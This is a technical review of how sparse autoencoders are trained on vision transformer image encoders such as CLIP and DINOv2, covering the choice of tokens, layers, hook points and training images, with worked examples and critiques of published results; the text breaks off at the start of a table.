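# Training sparse autoencoders on image encoders: recipes, architectures and open tools

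## Background: image encoders and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger network as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs are meant to make those activations readable. A single unit of a vision network often responds to unrelated things, such as cellphones and rulers, while a direction in an SAE's dictionary may respond to parrots and little else (both examples are from Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*). Image encoders are networks that turn a picture into vectors, which other systems use for search, for classification or as the visual input of a chatbot. The standard SAE recipes come from work on language models, and applying them to an image encoder raises new questions, such as which of the encoder's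 many vectors to use.

### Tokens and the residual stream

Most of these encoders are vision transformers. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of H by W pixels into squares of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A learned linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of D numbers, called a patch token, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The model also puts a learned vector called the CLS token (short for "class") at the front of the sequence. This token does not start from any part of the image, but its final state represents the whole image. The "Base" model has 12 layers and D = 768, and the "Large" model has 24 layers and D = 1,024. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens plus the CLS token, so the Base model holds 197 vectors of 768 numbers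 at every layer.

Each layer changes these vectors twice. An attention block (MSA) moves information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network (MLP) processes each token separately. LN stands for layer normalization, a rescaling step:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

The last term in each equation matters most for SAEs. Each block adds to its input rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Its dimension is the same at every layer, so an SAE of one design fits at any depth. A patch token in a late layer represents more than its own square of the image because attention has added information from all the others.

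In some models, a few patch tokens lose most of their local content. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that most patch tokens in the output of the largest DINOv2 model (an encoder described below) had a length, or norm, between 0 and 100, while 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens sat on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often plain background. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7% of normal tokens but from only 22.8% of high-norm ones. High-norm tokens held more information about the whole image, however. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier given one random high-norm token per image reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one normal token and 87.3% for the CLS token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, long-trained models reuse redundant patches to store global information.

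Darcet and colleagues gave the model dedicated storage by adding extra learned tokens, called register tokens, after the patch embedding step and discarding them at the output. In models trained this way, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, though they used four. Retraining may not be necessary, since *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) removes high-norm tokens from an already trained model by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. The number of high-norm tokens found depends on the cutoff. Darcet and colleagues chose a norm of 150 by hand, from a distribution with two clear peaks. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead uses the top 2% of norms in each model, so it finds "outliers" even when the distribution has no second peak.

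Three image encoders recur in SAE work. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image–text pairs to match each image in a batch with its caption. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which was trained to classify each image–caption combination separately as a match or a mismatch. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) introduced an encoder trained without text. A student network learned from 142 million curated images to match the outputs of a slowly updated teacher, both on the CLS tokens of different crops and on patches hidden from the student.

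These objectives constrain the tokens differently. DINOv2's loss acts on patch tokens directly. CLIP's loss uses only one vector per image, so its patch tokens need to hold only information useful for computing that vector. SigLIP gets its image vector from a final attention layer that pools the patch tokens (256 of them for a 256-pixel image with 16-pixel patches), rather than from a CLS token. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept that architecture but added a captioning loss and, late in training, DINO-style losses, one of which acts on individual patches.

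### The autoencoder

Let $x$ be one activation vector with $d$ dimensions, for example one patch token at layer 11. An SAE with $n$ latents computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The vector $z$ holds the $n$ latent values, most of which are zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a sum of atoms, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$. The autoencoder subtracts this bias before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so the atoms describe deviations from a common offset. The second bias, $b_{\text{enc}}$, adjusts the threshold above which each latent activates. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ over many activation vectors. The image encoder stays frozen, and training needs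 no labels.

The function $\sigma$ enforces sparsity, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, compare the two basic versions:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds $\lambda\|z\|_1$, a multiple of the sum of the latent values, to the loss.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

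Later rules such as BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number of active latents vary from input to input.

An SAE usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions, whereas an ordinary autoencoder has a narrow middle layer. The reason is superposition, the hypothesis that neural networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has room for at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each image involves only a few concepts, a network can give each of several thousand concepts its own direction with only slight interference between them. An SAE with only 768 latents would have too few to represent each of those directions separately.

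When $n$ exceeds $d$, infinitely many combinations of atoms can produce the same $x$. Sparsity narrows the choice but does not guarantee a meaningful answer. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent, which could reconstruct every activation perfectly by assigning each its own atom, but would explain nothing.

### An example by hand

In a small example, the activation is $x = (2, 2, 2)$, the bias is $b_{\text{pre}} = (1, 0, -1)$, and there are five atoms of length 1. The encoder is the transpose of the decoder, as in Gao and colleagues' initialization, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is zero. Subtracting $b_{\text{pre}}$ from $x$ gives $(1, 2, 3)$. Each latent's pre-activation (its value before the sparsity rule) is the dot product of this vector with the latent's atom.

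| Latent | Atom | Pre-activation | Value after TopK with k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 | 0 |

Latents 3 and 4 have the largest activations, so the encoder keeps only those two. The decoder computes 3.0 × (0, 0, 1) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 3) and adds the bias back, so the reconstruction is (2.32, 1.76, 2). The input minus the reconstruction is (−0.32, 0.24, 0), which gives a squared error of 0.16. This is about 1.1% of the squared length of the centred vector (1, 2, 3), which is 14.

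Atom 4 shows the benefit of an oversized dictionary. With only the first three atoms, the best two would be 2 and 3, and the squared error would be 1. The example also shows why the encoder needs training. If ReLU replaced TopK here, latents 1 to 4 would all be active and the squared error would rise to 4.84, because atom 4 lies in the plane spanned by atoms 1 and 2, so the decoder would count that part of the input twice. Training moves the encoder's weights and biases away from this starting point and reduces the double counting.

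### What people measure

L0 is the average number of latents active per input vector. The designer sets it directly in a TopK SAE, but in a ReLU SAE it results from the choice of $\lambda$. Because L0 is a count and gives no useful gradient, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train with the L1 penalty and use L0 only to choose among finished models. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use "L0" for the share of latents that are zero, so in their tables a higher value means a sparser SAE. One of their SAEs has a value of 0.829 and eight latents per input dimension, so about 1.4 latents are active per dimension, which is far denser than a typical TopK SAE.

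R2 is the share of activation variance that the reconstruction explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so an SAE that always outputs the average has an R2 of zero. Some papers report the fraction itself as "fraction of variance unexplained" or "normalized MSE". R2 is hard to interpret without L0. For example, on CLIP's final embedding, Pach and colleagues got an R2 of 31.3% with k = 1 and 74.9% with k = 50.

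The expansion factor $n/d$ is the number of latents divided by the dimension of the activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi et al., 2024) used a factor of 64 on 768-dimensional CLIP activations, for a total of 49,152 latents. The same factor can produce different numbers of latents at different points in one encoder. CLIP's Large model has 1,024 dimensions in its residual stream and 768 in its final embedding, so a factor of 8 gives 8,192 latents for the residual stream and 6,144 for the final embedding.

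A dead latent never activates on a large sample of inputs. It receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it tends to stay dead, which leaves the usable dictionary smaller than its nominal size. Whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample. Zaigrajew and colleagues report a TopK SAE with 335 dead latents on its training images and none on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. For an image encoder, 10 million tokens is about 51,000 images if the SAE trains on all 197 tokens of each, but more than seven passes through ImageNet if it trains on CLS tokens alone.

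None of these numbers measures whether a latent represents one recognizable thing. Pach and colleagues proposed the monosemanticity score to measure this. It is the average similarity between pairs of images under an independent image encoder, with most weight on the pairs that activate the latent most strongly. They used DINOv2 as the independent encoder for SAEs trained on CLIP. The formula in the paper divides by the number of image pairs, but the reported scores of up to 1.00 are possible only if the formula divides by the sum of the weights, because a sparse latent gives almost all pairs a weight of zero.

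In a test of the score against human judgment, people saw the top 16 images for each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority's choice matched the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement was 55.7%, not far above chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score therefore separates good latents from bad ones better than it ranks good ones. A latent that fires on only two near-identical photographs would also get a very high score.

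In the same experiments, about 90% of the SAE's latents scored higher than the layer's original units even with an expansion factor of 1, which gives the dictionary no extra atoms. This bears on the superposition argument because much of the improvement in readability seems to come from sparsity rather than dictionary size.

### From language models to image encoders

Sparse coding was linked to vision early on. In 1997 Olshausen and Field asked whether the brain's primary visual cortex might use an overcomplete set of basis patterns, and in 2013 Makhzani and Frey used k-sparse autoencoders, the predecessors of TopK SAEs, to learn image representations. SAEs later became well known through work on text. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Cunningham and colleagues, trained them on the activations of transformer language models and found many latents with a clear meaning.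 Much larger SAEs followed in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained one with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million stayed alive, and Gao and colleagues trained one on GPT-4 with 16 million latents, of which only 7% were dead.

Work on SAEs for image encoders also began in 2024. In April, Hugo Fry published SAE latents from CLIP's vision transformer, and Daujotas used such latents to edit the output of an image generator. Rao and colleagues named latents with words from CLIP's text encoder and built a classifier on top of them. In December, Lim and colleagues trained on every token of CLIP's eleventh layer, including patch tokens, which let them mark where in a picture a latent was active. Early in 2025, Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2. They found CLIP latents for Brazilian imagery and for crashes of all kinds but no reliable counterparts in DINOv2, though they made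 the comparison by looking through examples by hand. Zaigrajew and colleagues and Pach and colleagues then both applied nested "Matryoshka" dictionaries to CLIP, only months after these were first used in language-model SAEs.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the oldest recipe, ReLU with an L1 penalty, to train 8,192 latents on 768-dimensional patch activations. But some recipes did not transfer smoothly. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs of identical design on language, vision, protein and genomic models. They could get a dictionary without dead latents for every language model, but for many of the vision and protein models even the best configuration left most latents dead.

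## Which tokens and which layers to train on

An SAE can only learn directions that occur in its training vectors, so the choice of vectors comes before every other setting. A Base model produces 197 tokens per image at each of its 12 layers. Research groups have trained on very different tokens and layers, and few compared their choice with an alternative.

### Four ways to choose tokens

The simplest option is to train on the CLS token alone. Each image yields one vector, and each latent describes the image as a whole, so its value can be used to label, sort or retrieve images. It cannot show where in the image a concept appears, and edits affect the whole image. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained TopK SAEs on CLIP's CLS tokens, amplified the active latents of each image and added the resulting change to the original token. Across three datasets and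 two CLIP models, this raised CLIP's accuracy at matching images to class names without labelled training examples (zero-shot accuracy) by 0.9 to 4.1 percentage points. Replacing the token with its SAE reconstruction usually lowered accuracy, by as much as 26 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Adding an edit to the original vector is therefore safer than replacing the vector with a reconstruction. Stevens and colleagues likewise add the SAE's reconstruction error back after each edit.

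Patch tokens give 196 vectors per image in the same Base model, and the values of one latent form a 14 × 14 map of where it is active. Stevens and colleagues trained on 100 million patch vectors, about 40% of those in ImageNet. Patch-level latents allow edits that take effect in one part of an image. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed a latent for sand in every patch in DINOv2, a segmentation head (a small classifier that labels each patch) relabelled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" or "water" and changed little else. They show this on selected images rather than as an average over a test set. A patch-only SAE doesn't give a single value for each latent over the whole image, so the user has to sum, average or count the patch values.

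Lim and colleagues trained one SAE, PatchSAE, on all 197 tokens, so a single dictionary describes both the CLS token and the patches. To score a latent for a whole image, they counted the tokens on which its activation exceeds 0.2. This rule favours concepts that cover much of the image, because a latent that barely exceeds 0.2 on fifty patches scores higher than one that is very active on a single patch. The dictionary kept most of what CLIP needs for classification, as zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.25% to 64.82% when the reconstruction replaced the original tokens at layer 11. With all latents switched off, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

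The way to cover patches with the least storage is to draw a few random tokens from each image. Neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other, so a full set of 196 contains a lot of repetition. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) sampled four patch tokens per image in *Beyond Semantics*, and Pach and colleagues sampled two tokens per image for their steering experiments. On ImageNet, that gives about 5 million and 2.6 million vectors per pass, compared with about 250 million for all tokens. An SAE trained this way can still run on every token of a new image, so it can still map where each feature activates.

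Pach and colleagues measured monosemanticity with SAEs trained on CLS tokens, but to steer LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP as its image encoder, they trained a separate SAE on random tokens from layer 22. LLaVA receives a grid of token vectors rather than a single summary vector, and the steering edit sets one latent to a chosen value for every token. An SAE trained only on CLS tokens would have had to reconstruct patch vectors without having been trained on any.

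### The PatchSAE comparison

The most direct comparison of token choices dates from December 2024. Lim and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on CLIP's Base model, changing the tokens or the layer while keeping the penalty and initialization the same. The table's last two columns show CLIP's contrastive loss (its image–text matching error) with and without the SAE's reconstruction in place. The fifth column, which is not in the paper, shows the average value of an active latent, calculated by dividing the sum of the latent values by L0.

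| Tokens | Layer | Squared error | L0 | Average active value | Loss with SAE | Loss without SAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLS only | 11 | 0.0009 | 25 | 0.22 | 1.904 | 1.986 |
| All | 11 | 0.0025 | 149 | 0.19 | 1.885 | 1.962 |
| All | 8 | 0.0010 | 182 | 0.08 | 2.034 | 2.063 |
| All | 5 | 0.0007 | 299 | 0.04 | 2.039 | 2.039 |
| All | 2 | 0.0005 | 243 | 0.04 | – | – |

At layer 11, the all-token SAE used about six times as many active latents per token as the CLS-only one and had nearly three times the squared error. The average active value barely differed, so the extra activity comes from the number of active latents. These results don't clearly favor the CLS token, because the errors are raw and CLS and patch vectors may differ in length and spread. A longer vector leaves a larger raw error at the same relative accuracy. The two SAEs probably also saw different amounts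 of training data. Both trained on 2.6 million "samples", and if a sample is an image, as the paper's input format suggests, the all-token SAE saw 197 times as many vectors.

Inserting the SAE lowered the contrastive loss by similar amounts for the two choices, 0.082 for CLS tokens and 0.077 for all tokens. A decrease is odd, since the SAE only approximates the original activations. The loss without an SAE should be identical in every row because the encoder is the same, yet it ranges from 1.962 to 2.063. The rows must therefore come from different batches of images, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

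Lim and colleagues also plotted how often each latent was active against how strongly. Both SAEs produced one cluster of rare, weak latents and another of frequent, strong ones, and the second cluster was denser in the all-token SAE. They found more interpretable latents in that cluster. But they count a latent as active in an image if any token activates it, so each latent in an all-token SAE has 197 chances per image instead of one, which may partly explain the denser cluster. The comparison shows that patches are a harder and more varied target than the CLS token, but not which of the two gives more readable latents.

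### Early, middle and late layers

Squared error in the PatchSAE results rises from 0.0005 at layer 2 to 0.0025 at layer 11. Residual-stream vectors usually grow longer with depth, because each block adds to the running sum, so the raw error cannot show which layer the SAE fits best. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) avoids this problem by normalizing activations before training. The study trained TopK SAEs on all tokens of every layer in three models: a ViT trained on class labels, CLIP, and DINOv2 with registers. It then estimated how many latents, and how many active ones, each layer needs to keep unexplained variance below 15%. Deeper layers generally needed more latents or more active ones, but the last two layers needed fewer, possibly because by then the model has discarded information its output does not require.

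The two studies differ on how easy early-layer latents are to interpret. For a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, Lim and colleagues found that the top latents at layer 11 represented the bridge, those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape, and those at layer 2 were harder to interpret. In the residual replacement study, raters found latents in the early and late layers easier to interpret than those in the middle, where some responded to things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects. The raters judged 640 visualizations per layer without knowing which showed SAE latents and which showed the model's original units, and 16 people from outside the field repeated the exercise.

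Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the two studies displayed latents. An early latent is often active on a single patch, and a viewer shown the whole photograph can hardly tell which patch matters. Lim and colleagues chose their example images by activation pooled over the whole image, which suits latents that cover large areas. The residual replacement study added the most strongly activating patches to its displays. One of its earliest latents detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls within a single patch. A few layers later, another latent responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animals. In all three models, lines and colours dominated the early layers and objects the late ones. Early layers also contained position latents, which are active in a fixed row, column or patch whatever the image shows.

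Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLS tokens taken after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23 of CLIP's 24-layer Large model, and on the model's projected output. They reported the monosemanticity score of the best latent in each SAE. With BatchTopK and an expansion factor of 16, the four layers scored between 0.90 and 0.93 and the projected output scored 0.85. With a factor of 1, scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, and with a factor of 64 every location reached 1.00. By this measure, dictionary size mattered more than layer. However, the score of the best latent among tens of thousands is weak evidence about the typical latent, and a larger dictionary has more chances to contain one that scores 1.00.

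### Why mixed token types cause trouble

An SAE trained on all tokens has to fit several populations of very different sizes. Only one vector in 197 is a CLS token, so the SAE could reconstruct CLS tokens badly with almost no effect on the average loss. The shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ also settles near the average patch token. If the average CLS token lies elsewhere, some latents have to use capacity to represent that constant offset, which carries no information about any particular image.

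Differences in token length are a larger problem. Suppose the SAE reconstructs every token with an error equal to 10% of its length. A token of length 50 then contributes a squared error of 25, and a token of length 500 contributes 2,500. If 2.37% of tokens have length 500 (the high-norm share in the largest DINOv2 model) and the rest have length 50, the long tokens account for about 71% of the total loss. Training would then concentrate on a small group of background tokens.

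Results from Ro and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on randomly sampled patch tokens and measured reconstruction separately for high-norm tokens. In CLIP's Base model, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.021 for high-norm tokens and 0.099 for all tokens together. In DINOv2's Base model, the fractions were 0.001 and 0.039. The SAEs also used fewer latents on high-norm tokens, about 13 instead of 30 in CLIP and 7 instead of 29 in DINOv2. High-norm tokens may be easy to reconstruct because they resemble one another, so the loss may not be the only cause. Average R2 can therefore be good even when the fit is much poorer on the patches that show objects.

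The studies here normalize activations in three ways, which affect the balance between tokens differently. Stevens and colleagues subtract the mean and scale every vector to length 1, so each token counts about equally but its original length is lost. The residual replacement study normalizes inputs to zero mean and unit variance. The third method divides all vectors by one shared number, which makes hyperparameters easier to transfer but leaves tokens with long vectors as dominant as before. A more drastic remedy for the imbalance is to train each token type its own SAE. Differences in scale can also kill latents, which is a separate training problem.

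### Separate SAEs for registers and high-norm tokens

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained four SAEs on layer 8 of DINOv2's Small model. For the standard model, they trained one SAE on all tokens and one on high-norm patches only. For the version with registers, they trained one on all tokens and one on the four registers only. They divided each set of activations by a single number, its root-mean-square length. Their method section describes a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, but the results come from TopK SAEs with six active latents per token. The checkpoints they released have 2,048 latents.

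Specialization did not improve reconstruction. The SAE trained on all tokens of the register model explained the most variance, 0.809. The one trained on all tokens of the standard model had the highest cosine similarity between input and reconstruction (how closely the two vectors align in direction), while the two specialized SAEs reached only about 0.63. Nearly all latents stayed alive in all four SAEs, so dead latents do not explain the gap. The amount of training data might explain it, because one pass over ImageNet yields about 5 million register vectors but over 300 million vectors of all kinds, and the paper does not state that the four SAEs trained on equal numbers.

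It is also unclear whether the "high-norm" SAE was trained on the tokens Darcet and colleagues described. Varma and colleagues selected the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms, which is the share of artifacts found in the largest DINOv2 model. The artifacts emerge in large models, so in a small model at layer 8 this percentage may select tokens whose norms are not clearly separate from the rest.

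Varma and colleagues had a vision-language model caption the patches that most strongly activated each latent. The captions for register latents described objects and other high-level concepts, while those for high-norm token latents described background and texture. But high-norm patches lie on plain background, so their captions would mention background regardless of what the tokens encode. Registers have no position in the image, and Varma and colleagues do not explain how they matched register latents to patches.

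They then switched off the five most active latents and measured the change in the model's final patch tokens. Cosine similarity fell by 48.17% for the register SAE and by 0.31% for the high-norm SAE, which they took as evidence that register latents matter far more. But switching off the five least active register latents caused almost the same drop, 47.05%. If only six latents are active, the top five and bottom five share four, so similar results are expected. If the bottom five were already inactive, switching them off changes nothing, and the drop must come from replacing the registers with a poor reconstruction. In a further test, replacing one register with its average barely changed the output, while replacing two lowered similarity by about 0.50. The model clearly depends on the registers themselves, but switching off latents in this way gives little evidence about which register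 latents it depends on.

Separate SAEs are therefore useful for studying one token type on its own. The available evidence, which comes from one layer of one small model, does not yet show that they produce better dictionaries.

### Local and whole-image latents

Leaving out the CLS token does not leave out whole-image information, because attention writes it into patch tokens too. Ro and colleagues tried to measure how many latents in a patch-trained SAE reflect local content and how many reflect the wider image. They call this property a latent's information scope, and their test works as follows:

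1. Find the five images that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Enlarge each image slightly and cut two crops from it, the second shifted by one patch to the right and one down. The overlapping patches contain identical pixels but have different positions and slightly different surroundings.
3. Run both crops through the encoder and the SAE, and map where the latent is active within the overlap.
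4. Scale each map to sum to 1 and compute the earth mover's distance, the average distance that activity must travel to turn one map into the other.
5. Divide by the diagonal of the overlap and average over the five images.

The result is the Contextual Dependency Score. A latent for dog noses should stay on the nose in both crops and score close to zero. A latent that jumps to another part of the image after a small shift must depend on something other than the patch's own content. Ro and colleagues found a large peak at low scores and smaller peaks at higher scores, and set the cutoff between the large peak and the smaller ones. For the Base model, the cutoff is 0.14, or about 2.6 patch widths of movement. They call latents below the cutoff local and those above it global.

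The test was motivated by high-norm tokens, which move around in the same way. In CLIP's Base model, a one-patch shift moved the CLS token's attention to high-norm patches by 5.4 patch widths on average, compared with 2.5 for its attention to other patches. Global latents were concentrated on these high-norm tokens. As a group, they had an average activation of 83 on high-norm tokens and 1.7 on the rest, while local latents averaged 10 on high-norm tokens and 32 on the rest.

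To see what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained linear classifiers on the remainder. The tasks included ImageNet classification from the averaged patches and segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, with segmentation scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions.

| CLIP model | Global latents | ImageNet accuracy, original | Without global | Without local | ADE20K overlap, original | Without global | Without local |
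| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 29% | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| Large | 15% | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 | 26.7 | 26.4 | 13.9 |
| Large, 336-pixel | 32% | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 15.5 |

Segmentation depends heavily on the local latents and hardly at all on the global ones. The Base versions of DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and DeiT3 (a ViT trained on class labels) gave the same result. Part of the gap must come from size, since the local group contains most of the dictionary and most of the activity on ordinary patches, and the experiment had no control that removed a random group of the same size. The classification results are less clear. In the 336-pixel model, removing either group improved accuracy, so a small gain doesn't necessarily mean that the removed latents were useless.

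The score measures how stable a latent's location is, which is only indirect evidence of its scope. A position latent that always fires at the same grid square, whatever the picture shows, would move by 1.4 patch widths relative to the picture. That is well under the Base model's cutoff, so the latent would count as local. The test is still useful to anyone who uses latents for localization, because a one-patch shift can rearrange the maps of 15% to 32% of the latents in these patch-trained dictionaries, and those maps are not evidence of where the concept is.

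### The hook point

Specifying which vectors to use requires a hook point as well as a layer. The hook point is the exact place in the computation where the researcher copies out the activations. A late layer has at least three: the residual stream, the same vector after layer normalization, and the embedding after CLIP's final projection. Layer numbers can also be ambiguous. Lim and colleagues count from 1, so their "layer 11" is the second-last of 12, but it would be the last in a paper that counts from 0.

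Layer normalization computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - m(x)}{s(x)} + c$$

where $m(x)$ and $s(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own entries, and $g$ and $c$ are learned vectors. The fraction always has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 32 for a 1,024-dimensional model, whatever the length of $x$. An SAE hooked after this step therefore avoids most of the imbalance between long and short tokens. But the next block expects the unnormalized running sum, so anyone who edits normalized vectors mid-network has to restore the original scale first. Stevens and colleagues took activations from layer 11 of 12 "after all normalization", a phrase that leaves the exact point open, and then normalized each vector again themselves. A reader who wants to reuse such an SAE needs the code as well as the paper.

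The final projection in CLIP's Large model discards at least 256 dimensions of the residual stream. What remains is the vector that CLIP compares with text. Atoms trained there live in the same space as text embeddings, which makes it possible to name latents with words. The effect of an edit is also easy to calculate. If $t$ is the text embedding of a class name and an edit adds $\delta$ times atom $d_i$ to the image embedding $x$, then before any rescaling

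$$(x + \delta d_i)\cdot t = x \cdot t + \delta\,(d_i \cdot t)$$

An edit to the residual stream of an earlier layer has no such formula, because the remaining blocks transform it. Such an edit can affect computation that is no longer visible in the projected embedding, and if applied to individual patch tokens, it can target part of the image.

CLIP computes its image embedding from the final CLS token, so editing the final patch tokens cannot change the embedding. Those patch tokens still contain plenty of information, as the linear classifiers of Ro and colleagues show. To affect the embedding, an edit to patch tokens has to happen at least one layer earlier, where the last attention block can still pass it on to the CLS token. SigLIP pools its final patch tokens, so edits to them at the last layer can change its embedding. Likewise, for any downstream system, the SAE has to be applied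 to the tokens the system uses, at or before the point where it takes them from the encoder.

### Matching the choice to the purpose

Most of these recommendations follow from how the encoders work rather than from experiments. "Partly" means that a comparison was made, but something besides the choice being tested also varied, or the measure was weak.

| Purpose | Tokens | Layer and hook point | Controlled comparison? |
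| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label, sort or retrieve whole images | CLS | Late residual stream or projected embedding | Partly: Pach and colleagues varied the layer with a fixed recipe, but compared only the best latents |
| Name latents with words, or steer CLIP's zero-shot classification | CLS | Projected embedding | No: follows from the architecture |
| Show where objects and parts are | Patches, all or sampled; check for global latents | Second-last layer | Partly: Lim and colleagues compared four layers, but judged the maps by example |
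| Edit what a chatbot or segmentation head receives | The tokens that system reads | At or before the layer it reads from | No: follows from the architecture |
| Study edges, colours and positions | Patches | Early layers, with the top patches displayed | Yes, for depth: blind ratings at every layer in the residual replacement study |
| Follow a computation through the network | All tokens | Residual stream of every layer | Yes, for the reconstruction cost of each layer; no, for the choice of tokens |
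| Study registers or high-norm tokens | One SAE per token type, plus one on all tokens | A layer where these tokens clearly stand out | Partly: Varma and colleagues compared token sets at one layer of one small model, possibly with unequal data |

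## Which images to train on, and how many

Once the tokens and the layer are fixed, the image collection determines which concepts an SAE encounters and how often. Frequency matters because training minimizes an average error. Suppose that a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation in a share $p$ of the training vectors. The SAE's bias absorbs the concept's average contribution, which has length $pa$. If no latent represents the concept, the average squared error that remains along its direction is

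$$a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

An atom for the concept can remove at most this much error, so a concept found in 12% of the vectors offers about 106 times as much improvement as an equally strong concept found in 0.1% of them. The improvement falls to zero at $p = 1$, because a concept present in every vector becomes part of the bias. For example, an SAE trained only on photographs of insects gains nothing by learning a latent for "insect". This is only a rough guide, because real concepts overlap and compete for a limited number of active latents.

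### ImageNet, web images and specialist collections

ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-category version of ImageNet, contains 1.28 million photographs, or about 1,300 per category. Most show one main object. About 120 categories are dog breeds, so dogs make up roughly 12% of the images. Very few categories describe people. A dictionary trained on ImageNet should therefore have many atoms for differences between dogs and few for charts or handwriting.

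SAE training ignores ImageNet's category labels, so the dictionary can also pick up whatever else the photographs contain. ImageNet has no categories for countries, but the CLIP SAE that Stevens and colleagues trained on it has a latent for German symbols and another that responds to a portrait of George Washington but not to one of Louis XIV. They found no reliable equivalents in DINOv2. DINOv2 may not represent these concepts, or it may represent them so weakly that its SAE didn't learn latents for them from the few relevant ImageNet photographs. Both SAEs used the same images, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

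Web collections such as CC3M and CC12M contain roughly 3 and 12 million images, each paired with a description from a web page. They probably contain more portraits, products and press photographs than ImageNet. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on CC3M and found latents for smiles, beards and groups of three. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 latents on CLIP's patch vectors from CC12M, after smoothing the vectors to make those of similar patches more alike. Its named latents include "sun lounger", "vintage lace" and "alloy wheels", which are all likely subjects of product photographs. The researchers selected these examples for display, so they illustrate the likely bias but don't measure it.

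Training on a specialist collection devotes the whole dictionary to one subject. Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, trained an SAE on DINOv2 activations from all the images in BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of insect specimens. Only 9.2% of the specimens have a species label, but the SAE could train on the rest as well. The researchers then looked for latents that made up a larger share of activations in one species than in its genus. These latents mark body parts, such as a band on a hind leg. A vision-language model described the marked parts, producing 80,000 trait descriptions for 19,000 images. ImageNet also includes insects, so a general dictionary might contain some of the same latents, but it would be less likely to separate the legs of closely related species.

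| Recipe | Training images | Amount of training | Images used to test the dictionary |
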